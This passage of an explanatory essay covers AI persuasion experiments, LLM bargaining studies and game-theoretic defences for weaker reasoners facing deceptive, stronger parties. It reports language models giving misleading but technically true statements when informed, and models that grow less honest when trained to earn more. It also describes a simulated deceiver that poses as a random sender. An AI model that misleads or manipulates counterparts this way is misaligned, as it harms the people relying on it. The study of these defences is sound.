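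People in these three experiments were therefore persuaded, and whether that helped them depends on what they heard. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Most of the effect also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

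### Giving real money

In the fourth experiment, the persuaders asked participants to donate to the charity Save the Children. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

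Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who spoke to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more and those who spoke to the AI gave about 21 pence more. More people gave something after talking to the AI, and those who gave donated more. When people made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, the experimenters could no longer detect an effect of either conversation.

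This experiment didn't include a slowed AI, so it can't show whether speed explains the difference here too. Participants rated the AI higher on every method of persuasion they were asked about, including its facts about impact and its help in planning what to do. These ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced. The canvassers also had to type each message during the conversation, whereas at work they might paste in prepared answers.

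The AI cost participants a few pence and benefited a charity, so it is hard to say that it either harmed or helped them. Persuading someone to give away part of an unexpected pound is also much easier than persuading them to spend $9,000 on a car. The experiment did not test spoken conversation or experienced salespeople, and a buyer would meet both in a showroom.

### When the informed side gets the worse deal

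In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), the stronger party's only advantage was information. Language models played both buyer and seller, and the main tests involved cheap groceries such as rice and soap. Each side had a limit, which was the most the buyer would pay or the least the seller would accept. In some games, one side knew both limits, while the other knew only its own limit and the range of its opponent's possible limits. The two sides exchanged messages and offers for up to six rounds.

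GPT-5.2 rated the honesty of the informed side from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full helpfulness. A score of 1 meant misleading but technically true, and 2 meant withholding information without lying. When one side knew more, all five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 as the informed side. Outright lies were rare, but misleading statements were common. In one game, a seller that would have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price. GPT-5.2 was also one of the bargainers, so its scores are less reliable than human ratings would be.

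The uninformed side was mildly trusting, with average scores slightly above the midpoint of a similar scale. Game theory predicts that the informed side will take most of the gain from trade in this situation, but the informed side got less than half with every model. The table shows its average share, where 50% would be an equal split.

| Model | Informed seller's share | Informed buyer's share |
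|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 35% |

According to Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the uninformed side opened with an ambitious offer and the informed side made concessions towards it. Suppose a seller would accept $8,000 for the hatchback and a buyer would pay $9,500. If the seller got 29% of the $1,500 difference, the price would be about $8,430. An informed seller who conceded this much would have misled the buyer and still left her with most of the gain.

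No people took part, so the experiment can't show how a human buyer would do against such a seller. A person might make a less ambitious opening offer than the models did, or believe more of what the seller said. A dealership could also train its model further before using it. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained models to earn more from bargaining, the models got better deals and became less honest. When they trained buyer and seller together, bargaining became aggressive, sellers came out ahead, and the two sides' total gain shrank.

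## Rules that protect a weaker reasoner

A buyer facing a seller with better software and a better model of her is unlikely to win by guessing what he is thinking. She may do better with a rule whose result doesn't depend on how clever he is. Game theory's clearest example is the maximin strategy, the one with the best worst-case expected result.

### A guarantee against any opponent

The table shows a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain equals the other's loss. Each number is what the row player receives from the column player in one round.

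| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | −1 |
| Bottom | −1 | 1 |

If the column player can predict her move, he wins every round. He plays Right when he expects Top and Left when he expects Bottom, so she loses 1 each time.

Suppose she plays Top with probability p instead. She then averages 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 against Left and −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p against Right. Raising p helps her against Left and hurts her against Right, so her worst-case average is highest when the two averages are equal. This happens at p = 1/3, where both are 1/3. She can roll a die before each round and play Top on a 1 or a 2. Even a computer that has studied every game she has played can't push her average below 1/3, provided it can't see the die before it moves.

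The die-roller can still lose over a short run of play, because against Left she loses two rounds out of three on average and makes up for it in the other. The strategy also gains little from weak opponents. A player who noticed that someone always plays Left could win 3 points a round, but the die-roller averages only 1/3.

She needs the die because people who make up a random sequence usually avoid repeating themselves. Suppose she plays Top in a third of rounds, as the maximin strategy requires, but never twice in a row. After a Top, her opponent knows that Bottom comes next, so he plays Left and wins 1. After a Bottom, she is equally likely to play either row, and he breaks even by playing Right. She now loses 1/3 a round on average.

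An opponent needs very little theory of mind to exploit such habits. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), people played an "employee" against an "employer" who decided whether to inspect. They thought the employer was a person, but it was an algorithm that tracked how often they made each choice and responded accordingly. It also factored in what its own past choices would lead them to expect. With its updating rate of 0.3, tracking alone would move its estimate from 50% to 83% after three identical choices in a row.

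### Where the guarantee fails

A player can calculate a maximin strategy only if she knows the rules. In the earlier game with two possible payoff tables, only the row player knew which table applied. A column player who also knew could avoid any loss by choosing Middle in game 1 and Left in game 2. Without that knowledge, she risks losing 2 a round whether she chooses Right or chooses evenly between Left and Middle, and no other mixture has a better worst case. A car buyer is in an even harder position because she can't list every clause that a contract might contain.

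The maximin strategy can also be wasteful in a mixed-motive game, where the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma that people played against GPT-5.2, a player who never cooperates is sure of at least 17 points a round, while one who cooperates might get nothing. A maximin player therefore never cooperates, and gives up the 30 points a round that each player could have had. For the car buyer, any purchase might turn out badly, and she loses nothing by going home. If she always chooses the best worst case, she will never buy a car, and she and the seller will never share the $1,500 that a sale could bring them.

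### Noticing that no explanation fits

Alon and colleagues designed a defence for weaker reasoners that still lets them trade. They tested it on the receiver in the ultimatum game, which a deeper sender had fooled by posing as one that made offers at random. With the defence, the receiver does the following in each round:

1. For every type of sender it knows, it simulates many games and records the offers it would have seen and the money it would have earned.
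2. It checks whether the actual offers form a typical pattern for that type.
3. It checks whether its actual earnings so far are within the usual range for that type.
4. It strikes the type off its list if either check fails, and never puts it back.
5. If any type remains, it plays as before. If none does, it refuses every further offer.

The pattern check detects repetition that Bayes' rule missed. Only 11 of the 285 billion possible series of eleven offers repeat one offer throughout, so eleven offers of 0.1 in a row are very untypical of a random sender. Alon and colleagues measure this with gzip, a common file-compression program. Repetitive series shrink more than varied ones, so the receiver compares how much the real series shrinks with how much the simulated ones do.

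The earnings check would catch the same trick. A receiver that accepts twelve random offers earns 6 units on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. The fooled receiver in the earlier example earned 1.6, four standard deviations below the average.

The receiver concludes only that none of its explanations fits the sender's behavior, which requires no deeper reasoning than before. The sender, which reasons more deeply, may know both checks in detail and plan around them. But to benefit from its disguise, it must at some point act differently from a truly random sender, and the checks limit how large that difference can be.

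### Refusal as a threat

The defence makes the threat to refuse every offer credible because the receiver carries it out automatically, and the sender, which can simulate the receiver, knows this. Otherwise, the sender could ignore the threat and expect a receiver that wants money to give in, because even 0.1 is better than nothing. Suppose six rounds remain. The sender would earn 5.4 from offers of 0.1 if the receiver kept accepting, but nothing if the first one set off the refusal. It would earn 3.6 from offers averaging 0.4 that pass the checks.

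Alon and colleagues tried five levels of strictness for each of the two checks and ran each of the 25 combinations 50 times (20 according to a figure caption). The senders still posed as random, but they had to vary their offers and give more away. In one setting that the paper illustrates, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

The deceptive sender that wanted to keep at least half the money played only when the checks were lenient, because stricter checks would have forced it to make offers it considered worse than no deal. The less demanding deceiver kept posing as random for as long as it could profit, then made an offer that set off the refusal.

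Narrowing the gap did not always raise the receiver's earnings. Against the less demanding sender, some settings left those earnings about the same as without the defence, and others cut them by more than half. The receiver avoids exploitation when a sender stays away, but it also earns nothing from that sender.

Under strict settings, the receiver also mistook truly random senders for impostors and refused their offers, which gained it nothing. As the algorithm is written, one of the illustrated settings accepts earnings only between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the simulated games. In any given round, a truly random sender would fall outside that range about 60% of the time. No setting was best against all three senders.

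In the zero-sum game with two payoff tables, the defence is to play a maximin strategy instead of refusing. The row player whose bluff had failed noticed that its opponent's replies were atypical and switched to the row with the better worst case. The opponent, which reasoned more deeply, then settled for the column where both players' payoffs were zero.

The published version, *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), assumes that the receiver knows every simple type of sender it might meet. People never have a complete list, so an honest stranger with unfamiliar habits could fail the checks too. The paper also points out that a deceiver needs some other type worth imitating. This suggests that a receiver could protect itself more simply by treating the imitated type no better than anyone else. For example, a dealer gains nothing by saying that head office sets his prices if the buyer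 haggles just as hard anyway.

### Breaking off among people

All these results come from simulations, and nobody seems to have tested the defence on people. The closest evidence about people is a model of how they play a repeated trust game. *A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction* (Hula, Vilares and colleagues, 2018) added irritation to such a model, and Alon and colleagues drew on the idea that an irritated player stops cooperating altogether. If people sometimes stop cooperating even when that leaves them worse off, a threat to do so is believable. But we can't tell from a model of irritation whether the threat makes a cleverer partner behave better, or whether people become irritated with the right partners.

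Breaking off can also be hard to undo. According to *(Re)building Cooperation*, a single failure to return trust can end cooperation in these games, and players struggle to restore it even when both would gain. Alon and colleagues note that when the two sides can talk, a warning may be enough, without breaking off. For example, a buyer might tell the dealer that she will leave if he adds another fee.

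An experimenter could test a protective rule against a machine like Dezfouli's profit-seeking trustee, which repaid investors generously and then exploited them. Half the investors would get the rule, such as to stop investing once their earnings fall below a set level, and the other half would play as they liked. The machine would train against people who follow the rule. The experiment should also include a fair trustee, to measure how often the rule makes investors leave a partnership that was going well.

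### Checking the car instead of the dealer

If the buyer can check the car, she may not need to know what the dealer is thinking. She can also check some of his arithmetic. In a minute, she can multiply each loan's monthly payment by its number of months and see that the longer loan costs $720 more, whereas finding the best loan on the market might take days. Checking an offer is often much easier than producing one, but she learns only whether the offer is acceptable. The dealer's software may have found a better one that he hasn't mentioned.

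A warranty makes the dealer pay if he is wrong or lying about the gearbox. Suppose a sound gearbox has a 2% chance of failing within a year and a repair costs $2,000. A one-year warranty then costs an honest seller of a sound car about $40 on average, while the seller of the faulty hatchback can expect to pay the full $2,000. The buyer has to read the exclusions, keep the paperwork and be able to enforce her claim. A dealer can undermine the warranty by excluding "wear", requiring her to have every service done at his workshop, or closing the company. The retired man selling privately may have a good car and still be unable to offer a warranty she could rely on.

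Mandatory disclosure laws make sellers state certain facts, so the buyer doesn't have to work out what their silence means. She still has to read and understand what they state, and be able to complain if it is false. A dealer can hide a fault on page 30 of a contract. If the law covers only faults he knows about, he also has a reason not to look for any. Disclosing a conflict of interest can even backfire. In experiments that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, advisers who had to reveal that they profited from high estimates gave more exaggerated advice, and the people they advised didn't discount it enough.

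Independent advice suits a buyer who couldn't interpret the facts herself. Suppose she is about to pay $8,000 for a car that is worth only $7,000 if the gearbox is bad. A reliable $100 inspection pays for itself once the chance of a fault exceeds 10%. She must be willing to ask for advice and find an adviser who earns the same whether or not she buys. Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024), in *Advice from artificial intelligence*, report that overconfident people seek less advice from humans and machines, so some of those who most need help won't look for it. The dealer can also recommend a mechanic who depends on him for customers, so the buyer has to judge the mechanic's motives as well as the dealer's. This is easier if she chooses the mechanic herself.

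Outside verification, such as a certificate from a testing station, requires less of her. She needs to know that the certificate is genuine and what the test covered. The dealer's best response is to prepare for the test. The hatchback's gearbox slips only when hot, so he can deliver the car with cold oil and get a genuine certificate. He can also have several testers inspect the car and show her only the most favourable report.

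Random testing makes such preparation harder, for the same reason that rolling a die protects the row player. Suppose an inspector can test only two of a car's eight main systems and picks them at random. She finds a dealer's one hidden fault a quarter of the time. If he gains $2,000 when she misses it and is fined more than $6,000 when she finds it, he loses money on average by hiding it, however well he predicts inspectors. This requires an authority that can collect the fine. *(Re)building Cooperation* cites earlier trust-game experiments in which third-party enforcement increased early cooperation.

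Warranties and inspections deal mainly with hidden facts about the car. They do little against someone like the sister-in-law, who knows that the buyer will pay to end an awkward conversation. The buyer could protect herself by deciding beforehand never to agree to a price on the day she hears it. The rule works only if she can keep to it, and a seller who learns of it may claim that another buyer is coming at four o'clock.

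### Warnings about AI error

A warning takes less effort than an inspection, but it leaves people to decide which advice to reject. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments with 175, 198 and 243 people. Participants played doctors who classified tissue samples by whether most of the cells were dark or light. A simulated AI labelled the first 60 samples. It mislabelled all ten samples of one kind, which had a 60–40 split between dark and light cells. Participants then classified 25 samples without the AI, which tested whether they had picked up its bias.

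In the first experiment, some participants read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others that 80% were correct, and the rest got no figure. In the other two experiments, the warning said only that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | What people had | Errors with AI labels | Errors afterwards, alone |
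|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Warning, but no AI | 4% | 6% |

The clearest result came from the second experiment, in which warned participants made significantly fewer errors overall, both with the AI's labels and after the AI's help was removed. In the third experiment, which repeated the second and added a group without AI help, the warning made almost no difference while the labels were visible.

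Vicente and Matute argue that the warning in the third experiment still reduced the bias people carried into the unassisted phase. In that phase, warned participants did about as well as those who had never seen the AI's labels, while unwarned participants did significantly worse than that group. But warned and unwarned participants didn't differ significantly from each other, so the support for this claim is only weak. The evidence on wording is also weaker than it looks, because the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups didn't differ significantly either.

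Knowing how often the AI was wrong didn't protect people by itself. In the first experiment, participants who weren't told the AI's error rate later estimated it at 22%, closer to the true 17% than either informed group's estimate, yet they made the most errors. The director task also showed that people can know something without using it. Warnings had no significant effect on how people classified samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, where they could easily follow the AI's usual pattern.

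The AI in these experiments wasn't a stronger party. People could do the task almost perfectly without it, and it had no incentive to mislead them. Participants could check the AI's answers by counting coloured cells, but a buyer has no such way to check a dealer's claims. A dealer who has to print a warning about his chatbot can also choose to describe it as 80% correct rather than 20% wrong.

### When the stronger party is honest

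Every rule that makes people warier will sometimes make them distrust someone who means well. In simulations by Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), reported in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, agents that reasoned too deeply about an honest partner became suspicious and did worse as a result. The defence based on typical behaviour could make a shallow reasoner similarly suspicious, just because an honest partner does something unexpected.

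Baines and colleagues conclude that people tend to hold past mistakes against AI advisers more than against human ones. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and co-workers in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model. A patient who ignores good advice because of such a warning is harmed, just like one who follows bad advice.

How much suspicion is worthwhile depends partly on how many people cheat. In *Predicting Dishonesty When the Stakes Are High*, pairs of strangers talked before playing a trust game in which the first player had $120. Nearly all promised to cooperate, but about a third of the players in each role broke their promise. The share among car sellers could be higher or lower.

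Suppose a buyer gains $1,000 from a sound car and loses $1,000 on one with a hidden fault. Her alarm rule goes off for 60% of sellers who are hiding a fault and 20% of honest ones, and she walks away whenever it does. If a third of sellers are hiding a fault, the rule saves her $200 per seller on average and costs her $133 in good cars she turns down. If only a tenth are, it saves her $60 and costs her $180. The rule leaves her better off only when more than a quarter of sellers are hiding a fault.

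She could instead respond to each alarm by paying $100 for a reliable inspection. When a tenth of sellers are hiding a fault, the alarm goes off 24% of the time, so inspections cost her $24 per seller and save her $60. When a third are hiding one, inspections cost her $33 per seller and save her $200. She is better off in both cases, and an honest dealer who set off the alarm by accident can still sell her the car.
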